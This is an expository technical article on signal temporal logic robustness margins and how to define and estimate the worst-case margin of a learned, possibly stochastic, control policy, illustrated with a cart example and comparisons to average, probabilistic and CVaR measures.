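# Worst-case temporal-logic robustness of a learned policy: definition, justification and estimation

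## What is a temporal-logic specification, and what does its margin measure?

A temporal-logic specification is a formal requirement on how a system behaves over time. It can require a robot to keep its distance from an obstacle at every moment, reach a charger within a minute, or wait until a gate opens. Temporal logic was first used in computer science to reason about programs, where the basic facts are true or false. Signal temporal logic (STL), which dates from 2004, extends it to machines described by physical quantities such as positions and speeds. Each run of such a machine either satisfies or violates a given STL formula, and the formula also assigns the run a real number called the margin. The margin is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it, and its size measures by how much.

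Much of the recent interest in temporal-logic specifications comes from learned controllers. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error against a reward function, but requirements are awkward to express as rewards. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor et al., 2024) gives the example of a vehicle that must stop within the next three seconds, which no reward encodes directly. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) makes a similar criticism of training from demonstrations. It describes verification as a proof that, from every starting state in some set, the trained controller produces only runs that satisfy the temporal-logic formula. The formula itself applies to one run at a time, so we consider a single run first.

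### States, actions and runs

The usual model is a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state s, the controller takes an action a, and the next state is drawn from a probability distribution that depends only on s and a. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action a in each state s. It is deterministic if it always takes the same action in a given state, and stochastic otherwise. One run produces a trajectory, the sequence (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁), and so on. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) uses the same setup, with the aim of making a temporal-logic margin the reward in training.

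A cart moves along a straight track towards a wall. Its state x is its distance from the wall in metres, a whole number from 0 to 5. At each step it takes an action a, which is 0, 1 or 2, and moves that many metres towards the wall. If the move would carry it past the wall, it stops at x = 0. If the cart starts at x = 5 and takes the actions 2, 1, 1, 0, its trajectory of (x, a) pairs is (5,2), (3,1), (2,1), (1,0).

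### Formulas and their two readings

The smallest STL formula is a predicate, a condition on a single moment. Each predicate has a real-valued predicate function h(s,a) that is positive when the condition holds and negative when it fails. Many papers, including *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026), define this function on the state alone. It can also depend on the action without changing the logic, because the signal's value at each step can be the pair (s,a).

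For the cart, let h = x − a − 0.5, where x − a is how far from the wall the move would leave the cart. Then h is at least 0.5 if the move leaves the cart a metre or more from the wall, and at most −0.5 if the cart reaches the wall.

Larger formulas combine predicates with "not", "and" and "or", and with the temporal operators "always", "eventually" and "until". Each temporal operator has a time window [m,n], which in discrete time is measured in steps from the present one. The specification for the cart is "always[0,3] h > 0", which means that none of the four moves, at steps 0 to 3, may take the cart to the wall.

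A yes-or-no verdict on such a formula doesn't show how narrowly a signal satisfies or violates it. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, give the example of the inequality x ≤ c, which is false whether x exceeds c by a little or a lot. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, plot two signals that both satisfy the rule "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within two time units". A little bounded noise is enough to make one of them violate the rule. Physical systems are noisy and their models are approximate, so an engineer would like to know which kind of signal they have.

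The remedy keeps the formula but changes what its parts evaluate to. Fainekos and Pappas developed this approach for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL in which predicates are sets of points. Donzé and Maler restated it for STL, replacing the sets with arbitrary predicate functions. Both readings follow the structure of the formula. In the table, ρ(φ,t) is the margin of formula φ for a given run, evaluated from step t.

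| Formula | The run satisfies it at step t when | Margin at step t |
|---|---|---|
| h > 0 | h(sₜ,aₜ) is positive | h(sₜ,aₜ) |
| not φ | it does not satisfy φ at t | −ρ(φ,t) |
| φ and ψ | it satisfies both at t | the smaller of ρ(φ,t) and ρ(ψ,t) |
| φ or ψ | it satisfies at least one at t | the larger of ρ(φ,t) and ρ(ψ,t) |
| always[m,n] φ | φ holds at every step from t+m to t+n | minimum of ρ(φ,k) over k from t+m to t+n |
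| eventually[m,n] φ | φ holds at some step from t+m to t+n | maximum of ρ(φ,k) over k from t+m to t+n |
| φ until[m,n] ψ | ψ holds at some step k from t+m to t+n, and φ holds at every step from t to k−1 | maximum over those k of: the smaller of ρ(ψ,k) and the minimum of ρ(φ,j) over j from t to k−1 |

In continuous time, infimum and supremum replace minimum and maximum. If k equals t in the last row, the inner minimum covers no steps and counts as plus infinity. The margin of the whole run is the margin at step 0.

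"Until" is the general case, since "eventually φ" is equivalent to "true until φ", and "always φ" is equivalent to "not eventually not φ". Computing the margin takes no more time than computing the verdict, and for a fixed formula both take time proportional to the number of samples in the signal (Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2018, *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems*).

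For the cart's run the calculation looks like this.

| Step | x | a | h = x − a − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The specification is an "always", so the margin is the smallest entry in the last column, 0.5. If the cart had moved one more metre at step 3, the last entry and the margin would both be −0.5. Because only the lowest value counts, the 2.5 at the start could shrink to 0.5 without changing the margin, which is one reason some authors have proposed other ways to combine the values.

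"Eventually" works the opposite way and takes the margin at the best moment in the window. Li and colleagues use the formula "eventually s < 10" on a run with the two states 11 and 5. The predicate function 10 − s has the values −1 and 5, so the margin is 5. The first state doesn't lower the margin, because one state below 10 is enough to satisfy the formula.

Authors disagree on whether "φ until ψ" requires φ to still hold at the moment ψ takes over. Donzé and Maler include that moment in their Boolean definition but not in their quantitative one, and Tumova and colleagues do the reverse. In continuous time, both choices give "until" the same margin if the margin of φ varies continuously and the window excludes the present moment. If the window includes the present moment, or if time is discrete, the choice can change the sign of the margin.

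Suppose the cart must keep moving until it is within 1.5 metres of the wall. The predicate function for moving is a − 0.5, with values 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 along the run. The predicate function for being close is 1.5 − x, with values −3.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5. The cart gets close at step 3 and moves at steps 0, 1 and 2, so by the table the margin is 0.5. If the cart also had to be moving at step 3, the margin would be −0.5. Either convention is defensible, but the verdict and the margin must use the same one.

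*Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (Renganathan, 2026) defines the horizon of a formula as the furthest future time needed to evaluate it. A run must extend at least that far for its margin to be meaningful. A predicate has horizon 0, "not" leaves the horizon unchanged, "and" and "or" take the larger of their two parts' horizons, and "always" and "eventually" add the end of their time window to the horizon of the formula inside them. The cart's specification has horizon 3. A nested formula such as "eventually[0,5] always[0,3] h > 0" has horizon 8.

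A run that stops before the horizon can have a misleadingly high margin. Under the convention that Bartocci and colleagues adopt for finite signals, an "always" formula counts as satisfied if nothing violates it before the signal ends. If the cart's run stops after three steps, the margin is still 0.5, although a move of 2 at the missing step would have made it −1.5.

### What the sign settles

A positive margin implies that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative margin implies that it does not. This property is called soundness. It holds for predicates by definition, and the table shows why every operator preserves it. The smaller of two numbers is positive exactly when both are positive, and the larger is positive exactly when at least one is. A minus sign swaps positive and negative, as "not" swaps true and false.

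Fainekos and Pappas prove the two implications above and point out that a margin of zero does not determine whether the specification holds. A point at distance zero from a set lies on its boundary, and the distance does not show whether the boundary belongs to the set. In Renganathan's example, when x = 5, the predicate "x ≥ 5" and its negation both have margin zero, but the predicate is true and its negation is false.

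Some papers still count a margin of zero as satisfaction. Donzé and Maler write that the verdict equals the sign of the margin, with zero counted as positive, but Renganathan's pair is a counterexample. Zhang and colleagues define a predicate as true when its function is strictly positive, yet count a run as satisfying a formula when its margin is zero or more. With continuous quantities, a margin of exactly zero may be too rare to matter much in practice, but it does matter in a proof, where a strict inequality is the safe choice. The problem doesn't arise for the cart, because x − a is a whole number and so h is never zero.

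### What the size guarantees

When the predicate functions are signed distances, the size of the margin guarantees a tolerance to perturbation. The signed distance from a point to the set where a predicate holds is the distance to the nearest point outside the set if the point is inside, and minus the distance to the set if the point is outside. Fainekos and Pappas build their predicates this way and prove a perturbation property. If a run has a positive margin r, every other run that differs from it by less than r at every step also satisfies the formula. If r is negative, every run that differs from it by less than |r| at every step also violates the formula.

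For ordinary real-valued signals, the triangle inequality implies that moving a point changes its signed distance by at most the distance moved. Taking a minimum, taking a maximum or changing sign does not amplify these changes. For example, if every input to a minimum changes by less than r, so does the minimum. A disturbance smaller than r at every step therefore changes the margin by less than r, so a margin that starts at r stays above zero.

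In the cart example, if positions can be real numbers and the four moves stay fixed, shifting every position 0.4 metres towards the wall changes the values of h to 2.1, 1.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which are all still positive. Shifting every position by 0.6 metres instead makes the last two values −0.1.

The result depends on how one measures the difference between runs. If each position is 0.3 metres closer and each move is 0.3 metres larger, h falls by 0.6 at every step and the run violates the specification, even though no single quantity has changed by as much as 0.5. The cart's h is a signed distance if the difference is measured as the sum of the changes in x and a, but not if it is measured as the larger of the two. Donzé and Maler avoid this issue by stating the property for changes in the predicate values themselves. In that form it holds for any predicate functions, but the margin is then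 in whatever units those functions use.

The guarantee is also conservative. Fainekos and Pappas distinguish the robustness degree, which is the true distance from a run to the nearest run with the opposite verdict, from the robustness estimate, which is the number the recursion computes. The estimate never exceeds the degree in size, and it can be smaller. Their example is a signal that stays at 0, with the formula "always (p₁ or p₂)", where p₁ holds between −1 and 2 and p₂ holds between −2 and 1. Together the intervals cover −2 to 2, so the signal is 2 away from violating the formula. The recursion looks at each interval separately, finds a distance of 1 for both, and returns 1.

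Fainekos and Pappas prove that the two numbers agree for a satisfied formula that contains only "and", "always" and predicates (or negated predicates). The cart's specification is such a formula, so its margin of 0.5 is exact when one adds up the changes in x and a.

The perturbation property covers changes in values but does not directly cover changes in timing. Suppose the specification were "eventually[0,3] x ≤ 1.5", with predicate function 1.5 − x. The cart's run would satisfy it with margin 0.5, but only at the last permitted step. If the whole run were delayed by one step, the positions would be 5, 5, 3, 2 and the margin would be −0.5. This does not contradict the perturbation property, because the delay changes one of the positions by two metres, which is more than the original margin. A run with a respectable margin can therefore be one step away from missing its deadline. Donzé and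 Maler introduced a separate time robustness for this reason.

A more basic limit is that the perturbation property concerns sequences of numbers, regardless of what produced them. In the test above, the positions shifted while the moves stayed the same. A real policy might well move differently if it were 0.4 metres closer to the wall, which would also change its later positions.

### Three meanings of "robustness"

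Most of the literature calls the margin of a run its "robustness", but the same word is also used for two properties of a controller. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) discuss all three quantities in *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems*. They define the robustness of a controller as the largest set of changes to the system's parameters under which the controller still meets its specification. In one of their examples, a cart balances a pole, and the same controller keeps the pole up under a push of 10 newtons but lets it fall under a push of 20 newtons.

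To avoid a name clash, the paper calls the STL robustness of a run its "satisfaction value". The minimum of that value over every trajectory the controlled system can produce is a third quantity. The 2024 version renames the first quantity "tolerance".

The *margin* is measured for a single run. The *worst-case margin* is the smallest margin (strictly, the infimum) over all runs a policy can produce in a fixed system. The *tolerance* of a policy is how far the system can change before the policy starts to violate the specification.

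A cart controller that always starts at x = 5 and plays back the moves 2, 1, 1, 0 has only one possible run, so the margin of that run and the worst-case margin of the controller are both 0.5 metres. If the wheels overshoot, so that each commanded move carries the cart a fraction δ too far, the positions become 5, 3 − 2δ, 2 − 3δ and 1 − 4δ. With a still standing for the commanded move, the smallest value of h is 0.5 − 4δ. This stays positive as long as δ is below 0.125, so the tolerance to overshoot is 12.5 per cent. No general formula converts the 0.5 metres into the 12.5 per cent, because the conversion depends on how errors build up along the run. Here they build up over the four metres of commanded travel before the last step.

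In the next example, the wheels work correctly but the controller is stochastic. At the last step it usually commands no movement, but with some small probability it commands a one-metre move. The run with moves 2, 1, 1, 0 still has margin 0.5, but the policy's worst-case margin is now −0.5, however small that probability is.

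## How does the margin of one run become the margin of a stochastic policy?

A stochastic policy can produce many runs from the same starting state, each with its own margin. *Data-Driven Verification under Signal Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) notes that the margin of a stochastic system is therefore a random variable, and that satisfying the formula is an event with some probability. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) applies this view to policies of the form π(a|s). The starting distribution, the policy and the environment's transition probabilities determine a distribution of margins. A single score for the policy has to summarise that distribution. Some authors use the average margin or the probability that the margin is positive. The worst-case margin is the distribution's lowest value.

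### The definition

A run is possible under a policy π if it begins in an allowed starting state, π gives every action in it a non-zero probability, and the environment gives every transition in it a non-zero probability. The worst-case margin of π for a formula φ is

inf { ρ(φ,σ) : σ is a possible run under π }

where ρ(φ,σ) is the margin of the run σ at step 0. With finitely many states and actions and a formula with a finite horizon, only finitely many different runs matter, and the infimum is an ordinary minimum. The cart example meets these conditions.

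In their 2023 paper, Zhang and colleagues write this formula for a system S under a controller C. They say that the controlled system "strictly" satisfies the specification if no trajectory, however unlikely, has a negative value. Their controllers are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the system. The formula also applies to a policy that acts at random, because the policy's choices only add trajectories to the set.

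Defining a system's robustness as the minimum over its trajectories predates learned controllers. *Mining Parametric Temporal Logic Properties in Model Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hoxha, Dokhanchi and Fainekos, 2015) uses this definition for deterministic systems, whose trajectories differ because their initial conditions and input signals differ. In one example, which simulates a car at many constant throttle settings, the engine speed must stay below 4,500 rpm for the first θ seconds. The minimum robustness over those settings falls to zero at a θ of about 2.8 seconds, so for any longer period some throttle setting takes the engine to the limit. *Resilient and Effort-Optimal Controller Synthesis under Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) has a yes-or-no version for disturbances, in which a controller satisfies a specification from a given state only if every trajectory does,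 whatever the disturbance.

A policy's robustness can also be described as a minimum "over the state-action space". This wording doesn't seem to have a standard source, and it is ambiguous, because a minimum over pairs (s,a) is not obviously the same as a minimum over runs.

### Three minimums over state-action pairs

Suppose the cart starts at x = 5 and follows this policy.

| x | Action (probability) | h = x − a − 0.5 |
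|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 (1) | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1 (1) | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 (0.99) | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 (0.01) | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 (1) | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 (1) | −0.5 |

The specification is still "always[0,3] h > 0". Two runs are possible. The moves 2, 1, 1, 0 have probability 0.99 and margin 0.5, and the moves 2, 1, 2, 0 have probability 0.01 and margin −0.5. The worst-case margin is −0.5.

The most literal reading takes the minimum of h over *all pairs* of states and actions. For the cart this is −2.5, at x = 0 and a = 2. This minimum depends only on the environment and the predicate function, so every policy gets −2.5, including one that never moves.

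*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) makes a related objection to an earlier safety measure, which counts the viable actions available in each state. A policy can score well on this measure without taking those actions. The paper instead computes the measure from the policy's own action probabilities.

A better reading takes the minimum over *reachable pairs*, the pairs that the policy can produce from an allowed starting state. These are the six rows of the table, and their lowest h is −0.5, which matches the worst-case margin. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) describes how to build this set when states and actions are discrete. The method starts at the initial state, adds every action with π(a|s) > 0 and every state those actions can lead to, and repeats for each new state. The policy can be a neural network of any size,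 because the method only needs its output in each state.

The remaining reading treats each pair as a *restart*. The system begins in state s, takes action a and then follows π, and the pair's score is the lowest margin of any run that can result. The policy's score is the lowest score among the pairs. If every possible pair is included, the cart again gets −2.5, because the restart can put it at the wall and force a move of 2. If only the pairs that can occur at step 0 are included, the result is the trajectory definition with the runs grouped by their first pair. Restarting from every reachable pair gives the following scores.

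| Pair (x, a) | h | Lowest margin after a restart |
|---|---|---|
| (5,2) | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| (3,1) | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| (2,1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (2,2) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| (1,0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0,0) | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The restart scores contain information that h does not. At (5,2) the cart is far from the wall but can still hit it later in the run. At (2,1) the cart is much closer to the wall, but the policy has already passed the only point where it could go wrong.

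However, restarting from every reachable pair changes the specification, because it evaluates φ at every moment of every run. The result is the worst-case margin of "always φ". This makes little difference if φ is already an "always" formula. But suppose φ requires a robot to reach a charger within a minute, and the robot reaches it and then drives away for an hour. A restart after it leaves begins a new minute, and the robot fails because it doesn't reach the charger again in that time.

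*Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks* (2024) defines a similar pair of measures for programs that control physical systems. One uses the states a program can end in from an allowed start, and the other uses the starting states from which every execution ends well.

### Why reachable pairs are enough for an invariant

The reachable-pairs minimum agrees with the worst-case margin not only for the cart but for every invariant, that is, every specification of the form "always h > 0".

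Let Rₖ be the set of pairs that the policy can produce at step k. For "always[m,n] h > 0", the margin of a run is the minimum of h(sₖ,aₖ) over the steps k from m to n, so the worst-case margin is

min over runs of ( min over k of h(sₖ,aₖ) )
= min over k of ( min over runs of h(sₖ,aₖ) )
= min over k of ( min of h over Rₖ ).

The first equality holds because the order of two minimums doesn't matter. The second assumes that every partial run can continue to the end of the window, so the pairs that appear at step k of possible runs are exactly the members of Rₖ. The same proof works with infimums.

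Only pairs reachable within the window count. If the cart's specification were "always[0,1] h > 0", these would be (5,2) and (3,1), and the worst-case margin would be 1.5. The result also covers a combination such as "always h₁ > 0 and always h₂ > 0", because this is an invariant whose predicate function is the smaller of h₁ and h₂.

The equality reduces a question about runs to a question about pairs, but finding the reachable pairs still requires following the policy and environment together. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, distinguish step-wise checks, which analyse single decisions, from multi-step checks, which analyse whole trajectories. In a step-wise check, an engineer chooses a region of inputs and asks whether the policy takes a forbidden action anywhere in it. They warn that a policy can pass such checks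 at every step and still become unsafe over a long run as errors accumulate.

A step-wise check of h gives a valid lower bound on the worst-case margin only if the region it checks contains every state that the policy can reach within the window. For example, the cart's policy passes a check that it never moves forward at x = 1, but the violating run skips that state by jumping from x = 2 to x = 0.

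### Why they are not enough for "eventually"

If a policy has only one possible run, and h takes the values −1, −1, +1 along it, then the margin for "eventually[0,2] h > 0" is the largest value, +1. The pointwise score is the minimum over reachable pairs, −1, which indicates a violation even though the policy always satisfies the specification.

An error in this direction is cautious, since the largest value on a run is never below the smallest. But the score is useless for most tasks of this kind, because a system that has to reach a goal usually starts outside it.

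Taking the maximum over reachable pairs does not give the worst-case margin of an "eventually" formula. That margin is the minimum, over possible runs, of the highest value within each run. Computing it requires knowing which values belong to the same run, and pooling the pairs discards that information. If the policy has a second possible run with values −1, −1, −1, the worst-case margin becomes −1, but the maximum over pairs is still +1.

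### Adding history to the state

The remedy is to store the missing information in the state. *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that must visit region A before region B. Whether the robot should now head for B depends on whether it has already been to A, which its current position doesn't show. For linear temporal logic, which has no numerical time bounds, a finite automaton can track such facts. The paper notes that STL's time bounds make a suitable automaton difficult to construct.

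They instead replace each state with a short history, in a model they call a τ-MDP. Each τ-MDP state is a sequence of the τ most recent states of the original system, including the current one. At the start of a run, empty symbols fill the places that have no state yet. At each step the sequence drops its oldest entry and adds a new state, whose probability depends on the last state and the action, as in the original system. The construction also appears in the earlier *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (2015).

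The 2016 paper includes the specification "visit regions A and B every 3 minutes" during a 10-minute mission. As a formula, it is "always[0,7] (eventually[0,3] in A and eventually[0,3] in B)". With one position per minute, any four consecutive positions determine the margin of the part in parentheses. This margin is therefore a function of a single state in a τ-MDP with τ = 4, and the whole specification is an invariant over these longer states. The proof for invariants therefore applies, and the worst-case margin of the specification is the minimum of this function over the reachable four-position sequences. If the predicate functions also depend on actions, the sequences must contain state-action pairs.

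A formula that begins with "eventually" requires extra information in the state, because its outer maximum covers the whole mission. One could add the complete run, but a step counter and the best value so far are enough. For the run with h values −1, −1, +1, the best value so far is −1, then −1, then +1. Its value at the deadline is the run's margin, and the worst-case margin is the minimum of this value over all augmented states that the policy can reach at the deadline. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) uses a similar device for "until" formulas. It adds a timer that goes down by one at each step, and the score is the best value that the run achieves before the timer drops below zero.

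Aksaray and colleagues add history because their learner needs it to choose good actions. Evaluating a fixed policy is easier because the policy can keep choosing actions from the current state alone, and only the evaluator has to track the history.

Longer states enlarge the state space. With six positions, the cart has 6⁴ = 1,296 conceivable four-position sequences, although the policy above can produce only two of them. *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2017) argues that history-dependent states scale poorly to the large or continuous spaces common in control.

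There is also evidence that learners find histories hard to use. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) compares methods that learn from past observations, with the STL margin as their only reward, against methods that track progress through the formula with a small state machine. The history-based methods did much worse on the full specification, which includes time bounds, than on a partial one. The state-machine methods still learned policies that satisfied the full specification in nearly every run.

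### Policies that can take any action

A more serious problem with using the worst-case margin for stochastic policies is that it depends only on which actions have non-zero probability, not on how large those probabilities are. If two policies have the same support in every state and run in the same environment from the same starting states, they have the same possible runs, so their worst-case margins are equal for every specification.

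Many learned policies have full support. A neural network with discrete actions usually ends in a softmax function, which gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. An exponential is never zero, so every action is possible in every state. For the cart, every softmax policy allows the moves 2, 2, 2, 2. The first three take the cart to the wall and the last would take it two metres further, so h is −2.5 at step 3. No pair has a lower value, so every softmax policy scores −2.5, the same value as the all-pairs reading gives.

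Suppose a softmax policy almost always moves 2 at x = 5, moves 1 at x = 3 and x = 2, and stays put at x = 1 and x = 0, with every other action in those states having a probability of one in a million. A run with margin −2.5 then occurs about once in a trillion runs. If the policy instead picks each of the three actions with equal probability, such a run occurs about once in twenty runs, but the worst-case margin is the same.

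Gross and Spieker show the same effect on a larger scale in their benchmarks. They trained policies for three small games and counted the states in the model they built for each policy. They then repeated the count with only the most likely action in each state, and again with no policy, so that every action was available.

| Game | Most likely action only | Full stochastic policy | No policy |
|---|---|---|---|
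| Freeway (reaching the goal) | 123 | 496 | 496 |
| Crazy Climber | 8,192 | 40,960 | 40,960 |
| Avoidance | 625 | 15,625 | 15,625 |

The stochastic policies could reach every state that the game allowed. If an invariant has no time limit and its predicate function depends only on the state, the policies' worst-case margin would therefore be the same as the game's, and training would not have changed it.

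Gaussian policies, which are common when actions are continuous, draw each action from a normal distribution whose mean depends on the state. This distribution gives positive probability to every interval of real numbers. If the cart could carry out any real-valued command, h would have no lower bound and every Gaussian policy would have a worst-case margin of minus infinity. If the cart clips its commands to the range from 0 to 2, the worst-case margin of every Gaussian policy is again −2.5.

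Cloete and colleagues compare Gaussian policies in a way that depends on the probabilities. Suppose a base policy violates its specification with probability at most ε in an episode of T steps, and a new policy's probability density for any action is never more than α times the base policy's. The new policy then violates the specification with probability at most ε·αᵀ. With ε = 0.1 per cent and α = 1.05, the bound is about 0.27 per cent for 20 steps and 13 per cent for 100 steps. Cloete and colleagues acknowledge that the bound becomes very loose for long episodes, but it still distinguishes a small change in the policy from a large one.

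### What the remedies change

Most attempts to keep the worst-case margin useful remove unlikely actions, either from the policy that runs or only from the evaluation.

Truncation changes the policy by setting small probabilities to zero, or by restricting a Gaussian to a bounded interval around its mean, and rescaling the rest. The worst-case margin then describes the truncated policy exactly, provided people deploy that policy. Clipping commands to the machine's physical limits doesn't have this effect, because every command within the limits remains possible. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) restricts actions from the start. It tests a controller while randomising the commands within a bounded set, then lets a learner improve the controller within the same set.

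A probability threshold changes the evaluation but not the policy's behaviour. If the evaluator ignores actions with a probability below 5 per cent, it excludes the cart's move of 2 at x = 2, and the score rises from −0.5 to +0.5. The cart still hits the wall in 1 per cent of its runs, so the chance of at least one collision in 100 runs is 63 per cent. The threshold's effect also depends on how the designer divides up the actions. Splitting a dangerous action with a probability of 6 per cent into two nearly identical versions of 3 per cent each would exclude it from the evaluation.

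Evaluating only the most likely action means evaluating a different, deterministic policy. For the cart this gives +0.5. In Crazy Climber, a game in which the player climbs a wall and avoids falling objects, Gross and Spieker found a collision probability of 0 when the policy always took its most likely action and 1 when it sampled from its full distribution. The property has no time limit, so even a small chance of collision at each stage can add up to certainty. In the other two games, both methods gave the same reported probabilities, 0.7 for reaching the goal in Freeway and 0.84 for a collision in Avoidance. Evaluating only the most likely action is correct if the deployed system always takes that action, but the result can be badly wrong if the system samples its actions.

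An action filter, often called a shield, checks each proposed action as the system runs and replaces those that could lead to a violation. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025) proves that such a change can be small. Its safe set contains every state from which some policy can keep a condition true forever with probability 1. If the original policy keeps the condition true with a probability close enough to 1, there is a policy that stays in the safe set with certainty and differs arbitrarily little from the original. The required probability depends on the environment and the policy, so the theorem doesn't provide a general threshold such as 99 per cent.

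A filter for the cart would block any move that reaches the wall. The example policy would then lose its 1 per cent of bad runs and score +0.5. But every softmax policy with this filter would also score +0.5, since each could still leave the cart one metre from the wall and the filter blocks anything worse. The score would have the right sign, but it would depend only on the filter, so it still wouldn't distinguish a good softmax policy from a bad one.

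Filters also need a model of what each action can lead to. Marzari and colleagues point out that if this model or its safe set is learned, it must also be verified. A filter that only prevents harm can also stop a system from finishing its task. In a drone experiment by So and colleagues, the drone stayed safe under a safety-only filter but violated the full specification. Their filter takes the entire formula and the drone's history into account.

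A threshold, truncation or filter is part of the definition of the score, so anyone who reports a worst-case margin should report it too. For a policy with full support and no such restriction, the margin describes the environment rather than the policy. It is much more informative for deterministic policies in a random environment, the case Zhang and colleagues consider, and for stochastic policies that exclude some actions.

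### When no run has the lowest margin

In continuous systems the infimum may not be the margin of any run. Suppose the cart is at x = 1 and draws its next move a from the numbers strictly between 0 and 0.5. Then h = 0.5 − a is positive for every move but can be arbitrarily close to zero. The infimum is 0, although every move satisfies the predicate. We therefore can't tell from a worst-case margin of exactly zero whether the policy can violate its specification.

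Authors who write "minimum" usually rely on an assumption that rules this out. For example, So and colleagues assume that each predicate function takes only finitely many values. Hoxha and colleagues assume that the initial conditions and input parameters come from closed and bounded sets. The margin then has a minimum if it also varies continuously with them, which it might not do in a system that switches abruptly between modes.

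Continuous actions cause another problem, because every individual action has probability zero. Calling an action possible when its probability density is positive doesn't solve this, because the density at a single point has no effect on behaviour. Suppose the cart at x = 1 draws its move uniformly between 0 and 0.4, so that h is never below 0.1. Redefining the density to be positive at the single point a = 2 would lower the infimum of h from 0.1 to −1.5 without changing any probabilities.

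The *essential infimum* avoids this. It is the largest number c such that the margin falls below c with probability zero. In the example it is 0.1 under either description. When the sets of states and actions and the horizon are all finite, it equals the ordinary minimum over possible runs.

The two infima can differ even with discrete actions if the formula has no deadline. In a system described by So and colleagues, the states are 0 and 1, the action is simply the next state, and the task is to reach state 1 eventually. Let the predicate function be +1 in state 1 and −1 in state 0, and suppose a policy starts in state 0 and chooses each action by tossing a fair coin. It reaches state 1 with probability 1, so the essential infimum is +1. But the run that stays at 0 forever never takes an action of probability zero, so the infimum over all runs that avoid such actions is −1. With a deadline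 of n steps, the run of zeros has probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is positive, so both infima are −1.

The essential infimum requires a probability distribution over runs. If the specification allows a set of starting states without giving them probabilities, the natural definition takes the essential infimum over runs from each starting state, and then the infimum over starting states. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats starting states the same way, checking whether the probability of failure within k steps is at most some threshold from every one of them. If the threshold is zero and failure means a negative margin, this is equivalent to checking whether the worst-case margin defined above is at least zero.

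## Why take the minimum rather than an average, a probability or a risk measure?

The worst-case margin, the average margin, the probability of satisfaction and measures of the lower tail can rank two policies differently, and the minimum doesn't always give the more sensible ranking.

### The alternatives

Let ρ be the margin of a random run. The *satisfaction probability* is P(ρ > 0), and the *expected margin* is E[ρ]. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* and Aksaray et al. both compare a learner trained for a high satisfaction probability with one trained for a high expected margin.

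Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications*, apply two measures from finance to STL margins. They treat Z = −ρ as a cost, so a low margin is a high cost. For a level β between 0 and 1, the *value-at-risk* (VaR) and the *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) are

VaR_β(Z) = inf { z : P(Z ≤ z) ≥ β }

CVaR_β(Z) = inf over z of ( z + E[max(Z − z, 0)] / (1 − β) )

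VaR is the smallest cost that at least a fraction β of runs stay within. CVaR is the average cost of the worst 1 − β of runs. With β = 0.95 and the signs reversed, VaR becomes the 5% quantile of the margin and CVaR becomes the mean margin of the worst 5% of runs, so higher is better for both.

The cart policy from the previous section has margin 0.5 in 99% of runs and −0.5 in the other 1%.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
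|---|---|---|
| Minimum | lowest possible margin | −0.5 |
| Mean | 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × (−0.5) | 0.49 |
| Satisfaction probability | share of runs with a positive margin | 0.99 |
| 5% quantile | at least 95% of runs reach this margin | 0.5 |
| Mean of the worst 5% | (0.01 × (−0.5) + 0.04 × 0.5) / 0.05 | 0.3 |

The 5% quantile misses the crashes because they make up only 1% of runs. The worst 5% of runs include every crash, but also four times as many normal runs, which raise their mean to 0.3.

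CVaR equals the mean when the tail includes all runs and approaches the minimum (strictly, the essential infimum) as the tail shrinks towards zero. For the cart, it reaches −0.5 once the tail is 1% of runs or less.

### The case for the minimum

If the worst-case margin is positive, every possible run has a positive margin and so satisfies the specification. The mean, the 5% quantile and the mean of the worst 5% give no such guarantee, since all three are positive for the cart even though it can crash.

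A satisfaction probability of 1 is almost as strong a guarantee as a positive minimum robustness, since it allows violations only in a set of runs with total probability zero. But it doesn't show how close the policy comes to failing. A careful cart that always makes the moves 2, 1, 1, 0 and a cart that never moves both have satisfaction probability 1, but their minimum robustness values are 0.5 and 4.5.

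The minimum is also consistent with STL. "Every run satisfies φ" is an "and" with one part for each run, and STL defines the margin of an "and" as the smallest margin among its parts. This is a reason to use the minimum only if we want to make a claim about every run, because STL uses the maximum for some other operators, such as "eventually".

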